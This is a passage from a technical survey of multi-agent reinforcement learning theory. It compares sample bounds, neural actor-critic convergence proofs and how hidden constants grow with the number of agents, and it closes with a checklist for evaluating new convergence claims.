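where ρ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when information spreads more slowly through the communication network. For ten agents who all average with one another, ρ is 0 and the minimum is 2 × 10¹¹. If the ten agents form a ring and each gives equal weight to itself and its two neighbours, it is about 8 × 10¹⁶. In simulations with five agents, MDNPG learned well without anything like this many iterations, so the threshold is probably very loose. What the theorem certifies is still only an approximate stationary point.

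### Avoiding the product of action sets

A learner that estimates the value of every joint action needs samples in proportion to the number of joint actions. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by having each agent estimate only the value of each state. For each state and time step, the agent also runs a bandit algorithm, which adjusts its action probabilities using only feedback on the actions it tries. That feedback is the agent's own reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

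The other agents' policies change during training, so the same action can have a different value each time. The bandit algorithm must therefore work even if an adversary sets the rewards. It guarantees that the agent does almost as well, on average, as the best fixed action in hindsight. No agent needs to observe the others' actions.

The resulting certificate is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint policy, possibly coordinated by a shared random signal, from which no agent can gain by committing in advance to its own separate policy. A correlated equilibrium is stricter because no agent can gain even by changing its action after seeing the joint policy's recommendation. The table gives the number of episodes needed, up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of global states, A the size of the largest action set and ε the tolerance.

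| Target | Episodes | Needed when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated equilibrium (V-learning) | H⁵SA/ε² | A shared random seed |
| Correlated equilibrium (V-learning) | H⁵SA²/ε² | A shared random seed |
| Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games (Nash-CA) | ΦH³S × (sum of action-set sizes)/ε³ | Nothing shared beyond the state |

These bounds don't contain the number of joint actions, but they all contain S, which grows exponentially with the number of agents in problems like the row of machines.

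V-learning needs the shared seed because the trained agents replay policies from randomly drawn training episodes, and all of them must make the same draws. Broadcasting the seed once before they act is enough. Each agent also stores its policies from all of training, so the memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

Nash-CA, from *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021), needs no shared seed. It reduces the problem to single-agent learning and applies to any team with a shared reward. Its sample bound depends on Φ, the largest value of the potential, which is at most H when the shared reward is between 0 and 1. The bound's explicit growth in N then comes only from the sum of the action-set sizes. Song and colleagues note that in general games, where players have separate rewards, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can require a number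 of samples exponential in N, even with one time step and two actions per player.

These polynomial bounds do not contradict the exponential count in the matching game, because they guarantee only an approximate equilibrium, which can be much worse than the best team policy. With ten agents playing uniformly, no agent can gain more than 0.001 by changing its policy alone. Uniform play is therefore an equilibrium at a tolerance of ε = 0.01, although it earns about 0.003 and the best joint action earns 2. To exclude uniform play, ε must be below 1/2ᴺ, which makes the factor 1/ε² larger than 4ᴺ, so the bounds then grow exponentially with N.

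*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) extends V-learning to problems with too many states for a table by representing values as linear functions of features. One of its algorithms is fully decentralised if the agents share random numbers. A faster version needs a small amount of communication and, in the linear setting, on the order of 1/ε² samples, a number that still doesn't scale with the product of the action-set sizes. The learned policies depend only on the current state, so agents don't have to replay training to use them. The guarantee is still for a coarse correlated equilibrium.

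## What convergence proofs require of neural policies and critics

Most of the sample bounds above apply to learners that store values in tables or as linear functions of fixed features. Most practical teams use neural networks instead, and temporal-difference learning with a neural critic has no general convergence guarantee. The existing proofs for neural teams avoid this problem by making the networks so wide that they behave almost like linear functions, and therefore build on an older theory of linear critics.

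### Linear critics that average with their neighbours

In the 2018 model of Zhang and colleagues, every agent sees the state and the joint action but only its own reward, and the team maximises the average of all the rewards. A critic trained on one agent's reward alone would estimate the wrong quantity. Each agent i therefore keeps its own copy of a linear critic,

Q(s, a; ωᵢ) = ωᵢ · φ(s, a),

where φ is a fixed list of features and ωᵢ is agent i's list of weights. At every step, agent i does the following:

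1. It computes δᵢ = rᵢ − μᵢ + Q(s′, a′; ωᵢ) − Q(s, a; ωᵢ) from its own reward, where μᵢ is a running average of that reward.
2. It moves its weights a small step along δᵢφ(s, a).
3. It replaces its weights with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

The agents can choose the averaging weights using only local information. For example, two neighbours can give each other a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of their neighbour counts, and each agent keeps the remaining weight for itself.

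The method works because the update is linear, so averaging before the update gives the same result as averaging after it. The average of all the agents' updates in step 2 is the update that a single learner would make from the team's average reward, and step 3 moves every agent's weights towards that average. For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues prove that all agents' weights converge, with probability 1, to those that a learner with access to every reward would reach.

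The actors' step sizes shrink relative to the critics', so the critics can keep up with the changing policies. The policies then converge to a point near a stationary point of J, at a distance that depends on how well the features fit the Q-function. The theorem does not give a convergence rate.

The argument fails at step 3 for neural critics, because averaging their weights generally doesn't average their outputs. Suppose two agents each have a critic with a single ReLU neuron, which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Their weights are 1 and −1. For an input of 1, the critics output 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but a critic with the average weight, 0, outputs 0. Zhang and colleagues also point out that temporal-difference learning with a nonlinear critic may fail to converge even for a single agent.

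### Why proofs use very wide networks

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(x) = (1/√m) × (b₁ ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + b_m ReLU(w_m · x)),

where each sign b is fixed at +1 or −1 and training changes only the weight vectors w. The weights start at random values of size about 1. Suppose training may move all the weights together by a distance of at most B. Spread over m neurons, that is about B/√m each, which is tiny when m is large. The output can still change by as much as B, because many small changes add up.

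For a given input, a neuron can switch on or off only if its starting value w · x was closer to zero than the distance its weights have moved. The expected number of neurons that can switch is at most of order B√m. With B = 1 and a constant of 1, the bound is 100 of 10,000 neurons (1%) or 1,000 of a million (0.1%). As long as no neuron switches, the output is a linear function of the weights.

In the overparameterised regime, where the network is very wide, the critic is nearly linear, and its features come from the network's random starting weights. Temporal-difference learning then ends close to the best approximation these features allow, as it does for any linear critic, but the network cannot learn features of its own.

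### The algorithm of Dai and colleagues

*Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a team with private rewards. As in the 2018 model, every agent sees the global state and the joint action. The neighbours an agent can communicate with may change at every step, as long as the links that appear within any window of a fixed length together connect the whole team.

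Each agent's critic has N blocks of m neurons, one block for each agent in the team:

Q̂(s, a) = (mN)⁻ᵖ × Σⱼ Σᵣ bⱼᵣ ReLU(wⱼᵣ · xⱼ).

Here j runs over the agents and r over the m neurons in a block. The vector xⱼ has length 1 and describes the global state and agent j's action. The exponent p is fixed and above 1/2. Agent i's policy network is a copy of block i. It gives each of the agent's actions a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. All the critics start from the same random weights, and the policies start from the matching blocks. After every update, a projection keeps each block within a distance B/√N of its starting weights.

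Training alternates between two steps for K rounds.

- **Critic step.** The policies stay fixed for T_c updates. In each update, agent i averages its critic's weights with its neighbours', makes a temporal-difference correction from its own reward, and applies the projection. It then uses a weighted average of all the weights it has had during the step.
- **Actor step.** Agent i draws n samples of states and joint actions and moves its policy's weights along the average of Q̂ × ∇ log πᵢ, again with a projection. This step needs no communication.

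Dai and colleagues multiply the discounted reward by 1 − γ, so J lies between −R₀ and R₀, where R₀ is the largest reward in absolute value. Their Theorem 3 bounds the expected shortfall from the optimal policy, averaged over the K rounds. Multiplied by 1 − γ, this shortfall is at most the sum of four terms, shown here without constants, logarithms and powers of B.

| Term | What reduces it | Explicit growth with N |
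|---|---|---|
| 1/√K | More rounds | None |
| 1/√n | More samples per actor step | None |
| N^(1/4) T_c^(−3/8) | More critic updates per round | N^(1/4) |
| m^((1−2p)/8) N^((3−2p)/8) | Wider networks | N^(1/8) at p = 1 |

The second row has no N because the theorem assumes that the variance of each agent's gradient estimate shrinks as 1/N. This assumption is reasonable in the counting game, where averaging the reward over agents reduces the variance from (N − 1)/16 to about 1/(16N). The constants also contain a concentrability coefficient, which may depend on N.

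### How wide the networks must be

Setting the last term equal to a tolerance τ and solving for m gives

m = N^((3−2p)/(2p−1)) / τ^(8/(2p−1)).

At p = 1 the width per block grows in proportion to N, and at p = 3/4 it grows as N³. The table shows the widths for τ = 0.1, with B and all constants set to 1.

| p | Width m | Ten agents | A hundred agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N / τ⁸ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
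| 3/4 | N³ / τ¹⁶ | 10¹⁹ | 10²² |
| 0.6 | N⁹ / τ⁴⁰ | 10⁴⁹ | 10⁵⁸ |

Each critic has N blocks, so its total width grows as N² at p = 1, and the agents exchange all its weights at every critic update. These widths are far larger than those of any practical network.

The number of critic updates, T_c, needs a similar check. Theorem 2, on stationary points, includes a term that shrinks as T_c^(−1/2), but the last line of its proof has T_c^(−3/4). Theorem 3 uses the square root of this term and has T_c^(−3/8), which is consistent with the proof.

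The part of the error that shrinks most slowly depends on T_c, the number of critic updates per round, and neither exponent describes it. The bound on the critic's squared error contains a term proportional to 1/√T_c. The proof of Theorem 3 takes two further square roots, so this term shrinks only as T_c^(−1/8), and halving it takes 256 times as many updates. Dai and colleagues absorb it into the width term by tying T_c to (mN)^(2p−1). This appears in the theorem as an upper limit on T_c, but the proof works only if T_c is at least that large. At p = 1, with the width in the table, ten agents would need about 10¹⁰ critic updates in every round.

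### A global guarantee that assumes additive values

Each block of the critic takes the global state and one agent's action, so the critic is always a sum of one term per agent, as in additive decomposition. Theorem 3 assumes that, in every round of training, the true Q-function belongs to the class of functions that infinitely wide critics of this form represent. This amounts to assuming that the Q-function is additive in the agents' actions.

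The two-agent game violates the theorem's additivity condition. In an additive function, the values of (a,a) and (b,b) must have the same sum as those of (a,b) and (b,a), but here 2 + 1 ≠ 0 + 0. The theorem does not apply to this game, so its guarantee of global convergence does not conflict with the trap at (b,b).

Additivity also makes a global guarantee plausible. If the Q-function is a sum of per-agent terms, the advantage of a joint change is the sum of the agents' advantages, so a joint change can help only if at least one agent's change would help on its own. A team in which no agent can improve alone is therefore at a global optimum, as long as it visits the states that matter.

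Some problems satisfy the condition for some policies. In the row of machines, if every agent services its machine with a fixed probability, every machine's expected future health is a linear function of the current states and actions, so the Q-function is exactly additive. But policies change during training, and if an agent's response to its machine's health comes to depend on whether it serviced the machine on the previous step, the Q-function can contain products of different agents' actions.

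Theorem 3 similarly assumes that a function containing the ratio between the optimal policy's and the current policy's probabilities for each joint action is additive. For product policies, this ratio is a product of one factor per agent. Suppose two agents choose uniformly between actions a and b, and the optimal policy always plays (a,a). The ratio is then 4 for (a,a) and 0 for the other three joint actions. Additivity would require the ratios for (a,a) and (b,b) to have the same sum as those for (a,b) and (b,a), but the sums are 4 and 0. In any state that the optimal policy visits, the condition can hold only if at most one agent's policy differs from the optimal one, which is almost never true of a team in training.

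This second condition is probably stronger than necessary. When the Q-function is additive, the other agents' factors average to 1 in each agent's term, so a sum of one ratio per agent would give the same shortfall.

Dai and colleagues also assume that the vectors xⱼ are spread out enough that few of them lie nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Taken literally, this rules out every problem with finitely many states and actions, because some direction is always exactly perpendicular to one of the vectors. This assumption is easier to fix, since random starting weights are rarely perpendicular to any particular input.

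### Wider networks that learn less

The exponent p raises a more serious problem. The agents' private rewards differ, which adds an error to each critic update. The bound on this error is proportional to R₀²(mN)^(1−2p), so the bound approaches zero as the networks widen only if p is above 1/2. Dai and colleagues chose the range of p for this reason.

The factor (mN)⁻ᵖ also multiplies the critic's output, however. Since the weights stay within a distance B of their starting values, training can change any output by at most

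B(mN)^(1/2−p),

and the starting outputs are also at most of order (mN)^(1/2−p). At p = 1/2 the limit on the change is B, whatever the width. At p = 1, with B = 1, ten agents and 1,000 neurons per block, it is 0.01, although the true Q-values can be as large as R₀. The policies face the same limit. With two actions per agent, training can change the probability of an action by no more than 0.0005.

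If B stays fixed while the width grows, every critic's output approaches zero and every policy approaches a uniform random choice. The theorem's conclusion can still be true, because Dai and colleagues define the optimal policy as the best one in the parameterised class. If that class contains only policies within the projection's limits, all of them are nearly uniform, so each is close to the best in the class. The theorem then gives little information about the best policy the team could follow.

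A larger B does not solve the problem. For the critic to output a value of 1, B must be about (mN)^(p−1/2). The width term in the theorem contains B^(9/4), and substituting this value turns it into

N^(1/4) (mN)^(2p−1),

which grows with the width. In the example with ten agents it is about 18,000, while J cannot exceed 1 if R₀ = 1. The difficulty arises because the proof borrows an approximation result from a single-agent analysis that uses p = 1/2. With that scaling, wide networks can come close to every function in the assumed class, but with a larger p and a fixed B they cannot.

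The same limit is why the communication network does not appear in Theorem 3. Dai and colleagues prove that the critics' weights approach one another at a speed that depends on how well the network is connected, but they do not use this lemma in the final bound. Instead, they use the fact that all critics stay within B of the same starting weights, so any two critics' linearised outputs differ by at most 2B(mN)^(1/2−p), which vanishes as the width grows.

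That step does not require communication, so the bound would be the same for agents that never exchanged anything and learned only from their own rewards, an approach that cannot work in general. In the simulations, however, isolating two of the six agents did affect the team's reward.

### Deep critics that see the joint action

Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods*, avoid the additive critic by giving each agent a critic network with D hidden layers of m neurons that takes the full state and joint action as a single input. Each agent updates its critic K times from its own reward without communicating, then averages its weights with its neighbours' for a number of rounds. The actor step uses M samples, and the agents average their temporal-difference errors before computing gradients.

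Averaging the critics' weights before a neural update gives a different result from averaging them afterwards, so an error remains even after unlimited averaging. The proof bounds this error by comparing the agents' average weights with those of a hypothetical critic that starts from the same weights and learns from the team's average reward. All of these critics stay close to their starting weights, where they are nearly linear.

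After T policy updates, the final policy's expected shortfall from the optimum contains a term of order 1/T and two error terms that further updates do not reduce. The first is the largest error of the best critic near the starting weights. The second is proportional to √ε_bias, where ε_bias measures how far the advantage is from a sum of one term per agent, as in the bound of Alfano and Rebeschini. The proof therefore does not assume that the advantage is additive.

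The remaining terms contain N explicitly, as the table shows.

| Source of error | Dependence in the bound | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in the actor step | √(N/M) | M grows in proportion to N |
| Critic updates | √N / K^(1/4) | K grows as N² |
| Width of the critic | √N / m^(1/24) | m grows as N¹² |
| Averaging between agents | N^(3/2) (1 − η^(N−1))^G | See below |

The terms for critic updates, width and averaging also contain powers of D, and those for critic updates and averaging contain a factor m^(1/32). The paper gives the total number of samples as order N²/ε³ for a shortfall within ε of the floors, assuming that K grows only as √N/ε. But to reduce the second term to ε, K must grow as N²/ε⁴, which raises the total to N³/ε⁵.

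In the last row, G is the number of averaging rounds and η is the smallest weight that an agent gives to itself or a neighbour. According to this bound, ten agents in a ring with weights of 1/3 need about 20,000 rounds to reduce their disagreement by a factor of 2.7, and twenty agents need more than a billion. The actual numbers are about 7 and 30 rounds. The paper states that G needs to grow only as the logarithm of N^(3/2)/ε, which is correct only if η^(N−1) does not shrink as agents are added.

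The width term also contains a factor 1/D⁴, so it shrinks as the network gets deeper. But the theorem requires each layer's weights to stay within a distance of order m^(1/32)/D⁶ of their starting values, which is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for ten layers of a million neurons each. A network whose weights move so little stays close to its linear approximation, which makes the width term small. It also cannot fit much, which makes the critic's error floor large.

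The step from small gradients to global optimality also requires the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of ∇ log π with itself, to have no eigenvalue below some positive constant μ_f, for every policy. Every small change of the parameters must therefore change the policy. ReLU networks with several trained layers never have this property, because multiplying one layer's weights by any positive factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor leaves the output unchanged.

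A policy class without such redundancy could satisfy the condition, but μ_f would be small. The theorem also assumes that ∇ log π has length at most 1, so the eigenvalues add up to at most 1. The smallest eigenvalue, and therefore μ_f, is at most 1 divided by the total number of policy parameters across all agents. The constant in the 1/T term contains 1/μ_f². For ten agents with 10,000 parameters each, 1/μ_f² is at least 10¹⁰, and this lower bound quadruples when the number of agents doubles.

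### Random features for continuous states

Tables cannot represent continuous states and actions, and a grid of fixed resolution grows exponentially with N. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses critics that are linear from the start and cover only a neighbourhood. Its guarantee relies on exponential decay instead of additivity.

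In their model, agent i's next state is fᵢ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, where fᵢ is a known function of the states and actions of agent i and its neighbours. The probability of moving to s′ then depends on exp(−‖s′ − f‖² / 2σ²), and this function has a useful form:

exp(−‖s′ − f‖² / 2σ²) = the average of 2 cos(u · s′ + v) cos(u · f + v),

where the average is over a Gaussian vector u and a random angle v. Each term is a product of one factor that depends only on the next state and one that depends only on the current state and action. The expected value of the next state is therefore approximately

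w₁ cos(u₁ · f + v₁) + … + w_d cos(u_d · f + v_d)

for d random draws, where only the weights w are unknown. The critic is the known reward plus γ times this sum, and the agents find the weights by least squares. These cosines are called random Fourier features. They can represent interactions between neighbours' actions, because f can combine those actions in any way.

A critic that covers the agents within κ links must predict all of their next states. Each agent's next state depends on its neighbours, so the critic's features must include the current states and actions of agents within κ + 1 links. Each policy can also use the states of agents within a fixed distance.

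The theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the summed reward per agent, so adding agents does not by itself make the tolerance easier to meet. The bound has a term that shrinks with training and an error floor that comes from the agents left out of the critics, the finite number of features and the distant rewards left out of the gradient. If the neighbourhoods and the number of features stay fixed, bringing the squared gradient within ε of the floor takes order 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

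More features reduce the floor but make the weights harder to estimate. The least-squares calculation inverts a d × d matrix, where d is the number of features. If the feature vector has length at most 1, the matrix's smallest singular value is at most (1 + γ)/d, which is 0.0019 for d = 1,000 and γ = 0.9. Small errors in the data can then cause large errors in the weights. Wang and colleagues prove that any conditioning guarantee must depend on the number of features. They also provide a test that can detect poor conditioning, though not prevent it, by estimating the smallest singular value at the policies met during training.

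They compare their result with a 2024 method by Ren and colleagues, which also uses features derived from local dynamics. That method assumes samples from the long-run distribution of states and actions, and its bound contains the inverse of the matrix estimated from the data. The 2026 analysis samples from the discounted distribution that appears in the policy gradient and separates the error of the features from the error in estimating their weights.

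The 2026 result still requires agents to know the local dynamics and rewards and to have independent samples. It also requires ∇ log π to be bounded, which excludes a common continuous-control policy that samples from a Gaussian distribution and squashes the result into a fixed range with a tanh function. The result guarantees only an approximate stationary point.

### Learned features and local observation

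None of these proofs covers a critic that learns its own features. In the neural proofs the features come from the random starting weights, and in the 2026 analysis they come from the known dynamics and random cosines. The neural proofs also require every agent to see the global state and joint action, while the 2026 analysis allows local observation but uses no neural critic. A proof that combined learned features with local observation would have to control both the error from ignoring distant agents and the error from critic updates that are no longer nearly linear.

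The number of fixed features needed to match one learned feature can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose N agents have two actions each, and the team earns 1 for one particular joint action and 0 for all others. A single ReLU neuron can represent this reward exactly. It counts how many agents play their part of the winning action, subtracts N − 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The designer must choose fixed features before knowing which joint action wins. Averaged over all possible winning actions, d fixed features can account for at most a share d/2ᴺ of the squared reward. Accounting for half of it takes 512 features for ten agents and about 524,000 for twenty.

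Training would still have to find that one neuron, which it cannot do before the agents have tried the winning joint action.

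## Finding the number of agents in an error bound

An error bound that doesn't contain N can still get worse as the team grows, because theorems usually leave out constants, and those constants can depend on N. One way to find most of this dependence is to copy a small one-agent problem N times, with no interaction between the copies, and work out each constant for the whole team. Each agent's task is as hard as before, so any growth in the constants comes from the proof, the algorithm or the way the theorem measures error.

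### Constants that grow with the team

The smoothness constant bounds how fast the gradient can change, which limits how large a gradient step can safely be. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a formula for this constant for softmax policies and a summed reward. If rewards are at most 1 and each agent's interactions total 1/2, the formula gives about 300 for one agent, 170,000 for ten and 8 billion for a thousand. If the agents don't interact, the true constant is the same as for one agent, because no agent's gradient depends on another's parameters.

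Part of this growth comes from the mixing time, which is how long the starting state keeps influencing the team. A large team takes longer to mix than a single agent because the starting state influences the team as long as it still affects any one agent. If each agent's interactions total at most ρ < 1, the argument for exponential decay shows that the starting state still affects a given agent after t steps with probability at most ρᵗ. The probability that it still affects at least one of the N agents is at most Nρᵗ, so the mixing time grows no faster than log N.

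When agents interact strongly, the mixing time can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose that at each step every agent independently copies the majority's previous choice 90% of the time and makes the opposite choice 10% of the time. The majority then changes about once in 3,400 steps in a team of 11, and about once in 5 trillion steps in a team of 51.

The contraction gap measures how strongly each round of learning pulls a critic towards its target. For a table with d entries, the gap is at most 1/(d − 1), because it is limited by how often the rarest entry occurs. If each machine has one binary state and one binary action, the gap is at most 1/63 for a table covering a machine and its two neighbours, and at most about one in a million for a table covering ten machines. In the 2026 proof, the bound on the size of the target weights grows as 1/gap, and the bound on how fast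 the target moves can grow as 1/gap².

Proofs also tend to assume that the critic's weights stay within a limit W, and the longest possible policy step is proportional to W. The same W works for local critics as agents are added. A single critic for the summed reward must output values up to N times as large, so W or the features must grow. A projection can keep W small, but the critic may then not reach its target, which raises the error floor.

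### Concentrability

The concentrability coefficient often grows fastest with the number of agents. It compares the states and actions in the training data with those that matter for the guarantee. For product policies, in which agents choose their actions independently, the agents' probability ratios multiply. If each agent chooses a certain action with probability 0.5 in training and 0.6 under the target policy, its ratio is 1.2. For the joint action in which every agent makes that choice, the ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, for ten agents, about 9,100 for 50 and about 83 million for 100.

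The size of the coefficient depends heavily on its definition. Some theorems use the largest ratio, which is 9,100 for the 50 agents. Others use the root mean square of the ratio over the training data. With two actions, each agent contributes a factor of √1.04, so the team's coefficient is only 2.7. It still grows exponentially with the number of agents, reaching about 18,000 for 500.

A large coefficient does not always mean a hard problem. For the non-interacting copies, the joint ratio also grows exponentially with the number of agents, although each agent could learn its task alone.

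An error bound can replace the joint ratio with a coefficient that compares only the errors its critics can make. Zhao and colleagues do this in a second result, for linear features and a fixed sampling distribution. If the critics' errors are sums of one term per agent and the training actions are uniform, the coefficient is at most √(1 + N|A|), where |A| is the number of actions per agent. For 50 agents with five actions each, the coefficient is at most about 16, while the root-mean-square joint ratio for a deterministic target is 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷.

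However, the theorem also assumes that the features can represent the Q-functions of every policy exactly. Additive features cannot do this even in the two-agent game, and the number of features needed to do it may grow exponentially with the number of agents.

### Theorem 4 of Zhang and colleagues

The bound on the squared gradient is of order T^−(1−a) + ε² + ρ^(2(κ+1)), where ε is the feature error. The detailed version in the appendix lists T, κ and ε, but not N, as quantities that the hidden constants do not depend on.

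Assumption 2 requires constants m_mix and ρ_mix < 1 such that, for every policy and every starting point x,

d_TV(P^ℓ(x, ·), ν) ≤ m_mix ρ_mix^ℓ for all ℓ ≥ 0.

The left side is the distance between the distribution after ℓ steps and the long-run distribution ν. The constants must be the same for all policies but may differ between teams. For N independent agents with two states each, m_mix must grow as √N if ρ_mix is a single agent's rate of convergence to its long-run distribution. Assumption 1 also requires a positive "uniform restricted critic contraction gap", and Assumption 3 requires a finite W.

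The proof of Zhang and colleagues contains enough detail to recover the two error floors:

16NH²ε² + 16N³c²ρ^(2(κ+1)).

H is the number of agents within κ links, and c is the constant from the exponential decay property. On a path, H is 2κ + 1, so the hidden constants depend on κ. The squared gradient of a summed reward naturally grows in proportion to N, so dividing by N makes the comparison fair. The feature floor is then constant in N, while the truncation floor grows as N².

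The N² in the bound is avoidable when the agents are linked in a path. The proof counts an error of cρ^(κ+1) for agent i from each of the N critics. But agent i's action changes the local Q-function of an agent d links away by at most cρᵈ, so a geometric series bounds the errors from distant agents. With ρ = 1/2 and κ = 2, the total error is at most 9cρ^(κ+1) for any number of agents, rather than Ncρ^(κ+1). The extra links that the stated bound requires as N grows are therefore unnecessary on a path.

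The term that shrinks with T also depends on N. The team's starting shortfall can be of order N, and the proof multiplies the gradient noise, also of order N, by the smoothness constant. Even with the best step size for each N, these two contributions add order N² to the squared gradient, or N per agent. Since the term falls more slowly than T^(−1/4), holding its per-agent value fixed takes at least order N⁴ steps. With the true smoothness constant of non-interacting agents, the per-agent growth disappears from both contributions.

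### Theorem 3 of Dai and colleagues

Dai and colleagues bound the average shortfall from the best policy in their network class. The term that shrinks with the number of rounds K contains no N, but it depends on L, the smoothness constant. Assumption 4 states that the gradient of J "is L-Lipschitz continuous", and the theorem requires K ≥ 4L² and an actor step size below 1/(2L). If L grew in proportion to N, as the formula of Zhang and colleagues suggests for an averaged reward, K would have to grow as N². The small output scale of these networks may lower L, but Dai and colleagues do not calculate it. With finitely many states, no finite L exists, because the gradient jumps whenever a ReLU neuron switches on or off.

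Assumption 5 is a concentrability condition:

(E[(dσ_k/dς_k)²])^(1/2) ≤ κ_a,

where κ_a has nothing to do with the κ of neighbourhoods. It compares σ_k, the discounted distribution of states and actions under the current policy, with ς_k, the long-run distribution under the same policy. They differ because discounting gives extra weight to the start.

Suppose N independent machines all start healthy, and in the long run each is healthy half the time. The coefficient is then at least (1 − γ) × 2^(N/2). At γ = 0.9, this lower bound is about 3 for 10 machines and 3.4 million for 50. If the machines start from their long-run distribution, the coefficient is exactly 1, so choosing the training's starting states well can avoid this growth.

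A third ratio appears in the condition u_θ ∈ F_(B,∞), where u_θ contains the ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the current policy's. Functions in this class differ from the network's starting function by at most about B. If 50 agents each have a ratio of 1.2, the ratios multiply and B must be about 9,100. The bound contains B^(9/4), which is then about 800 million. If u_θ contained a sum of one ratio per agent instead, B would need to be only about 10.

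N also appears in the lemma on agreement between critics, which Theorem 3 does not use. The lemma's guaranteed rate can be as slow as 1 − 1/(2N³) per communication window. A hundred agents could then need two million windows to reduce their disagreement by a factor of 2.7.

### The rate of Zhao and colleagues

The rate NB/(1 − γ) × √(log|A|/K) shows N openly, but N can also enter through the coefficients that multiply the estimation errors. Definition 4.4 gives them as

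φₖᵐ = ‖ d(ν\* π\*^(1:m)) / d(νₖ πₖ^(1:m)) ‖ in the root-mean-square sense.

This is the ratio between the optimal policy and the policy in round k, over the state and the first m agents' actions. Under Assumption 4.3, a critic with bounded error is also available, and the samples needed to train it are not counted.

Suppose the optimal policy is deterministic and each agent currently chooses its optimal action 69% of the time. If the current and optimal policies visit the same states equally often, φₖᵐ is 1.2ᵐ, which again reaches 9,100 for the fiftieth agent. The error terms summed over the agents are then about 960 times larger than they would be if every coefficient were 1, so the update error must shrink by the same factor to keep the floor unchanged. That error falls as T^(−1/4) in the number of samples T per update, so each update needs almost a trillion times as many samples. If the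 agents choose their optimal actions 98% of the time, the fiftieth agent's coefficient is only 1.7, but the bound averages over all rounds, including the early ones, when agents may choose those actions less often.

### The main results side by side

In the table, S is the number of global states, which grows exponentially with N when every agent has its own local state. "Not stated" means the theorem gives no dependence on N. The entries for Dai and colleagues' theorem use p = 1.

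| Result | What it certifies | What agents act on | Structure assumed | Memory | Samples | Updates | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradient play in stochastic games* | Small Nash gap | Global state | Every state has a chance of a visit | Proportional to S | N × polynomial in S | Sum of action counts × S × squared mismatch | None |
| Kuba and colleagues, exact updates in turn | Nash equilibrium in the limit | Global state | Action probabilities stay above a minimum | Proportional to S | Not stated; exact advantages assumed | Not stated | None |
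| Jin and colleagues, V-learning | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Global state and a shared seed | None | Grows with S and with episodes | Proportional to S | Same as samples | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026, Theorem 4 | Small squared gradient | Own local state | Interactions total less than 1 | Fixed number of features per agent | Not stated; at least N⁴ from the proof | Same as samples | Not stated; N³ in the proof |
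| Anand and colleagues, SUBSAMPLE-MFQ | Near-optimal value, if agents share one sample | Global agent's state and k local states | Interchangeable local agents | Depends on k | Depends on k | Depends on k | Order 1/√k |
| Zhao and colleagues | Near-optimal value | Global state and earlier agents' actions | Small concentrability; critic supplied | Not stated | Polynomial if coefficients are small | N² rounds of N updates | Estimation errors × coefficients |
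| Dai and colleagues | Near-best value in the network class | Global state | Additive values and policy ratios | N² neurons per critic | N² per critic step | Not stated | N^(1/8) at fixed width |
| Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2025 | Near-optimal value up to two floors | Global state | Almost linear networks; no redundant policy parameters | Critic width N¹² | N² stated; N³ by its own bound | At least N² | Not stated |

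The three results without an error floor all contain S, so they avoid approximation error only by treating every global state separately.

### One budget at three sizes

In a path of N machines, each with one binary state and one binary action, a central critic's table has 4ᴺ entries, one for every combination of states and actions. A truncated critic with κ = 2 covers at most five machines, so each agent's table has at most 4⁵ = 1,024 entries. A mean-field critic records only how many machines are in each of the four combinations of state and action.

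| Machines | Central critic, one table | Truncated critics, all N tables | Mean-field critic, one table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 6,784 | 286 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | about 100,000 | 176,851 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁶⁰² | about 1 million | 168 million |

Tabular Q-learning with a central table gives the strongest guarantee. It finds the best joint policy, and agents that see the full state can then each carry out their part of it. The table is practical for ten machines but impossible for a hundred. With ten, there is little reason to accept a weaker guarantee unless the agents cannot see the full state.

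The truncated tables give an approximate stationary point, which may be a poor one, and the error floor is small only if the machines interact weakly. If influence halves with each link and the N² in the per-agent floor of Theorem 4 is taken literally, going from 10 to 1,000 machines without raising the floor requires the tables to cover seven more links, and each table grows to about 3 × 10¹¹ entries. With the sharper argument for a path, κ = 2 works equally well at all three sizes.

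The mean-field table has no general guarantee for machines on a path, because the machines respond to their neighbours and not to the team average. Suppose a broken machine can break its neighbours. If the first five of ten machines are broken, only one healthy machine is at risk, but if every other machine is broken, all five healthy machines are at risk. The number of broken machines is the same in both cases. The 1/√N guarantee would apply if every machine responded equally to the whole team and the other conditions held.

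Even then, coverage would be a problem. If a thousand machines are equally likely to be in each of the four combinations, about 95% of steps fall in just 180,000 of the 168 million possible counts. Random play would practically never reach the entry in which every agent services its machine, whereas in a truncated table, five neighbours all choose service once in 32 steps on average.

### Checking a new claim

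1. Identify the certificate and the class of policies it compares with. If the theorem promises the global optimum for independent agents, find the assumption that excludes the two-agent game with two equilibria.
2. List what each agent must observe, both in training and when it acts. Rule out the theorem if the real agents see less.
3. Convert the tolerance to a per-agent figure, so that a summed and an averaged reward give the same answer.
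4. Collect every constant from the assumptions, the O(·) terms and the conditions such as "for sufficiently large T". Compute each one for N copies of a one-agent problem that do not interact.
5. Insert the actual N and γ and compare the bound with the largest return the team could earn. If the bound is larger, the theorem may still show how the error scales, but it certifies nothing about that team.

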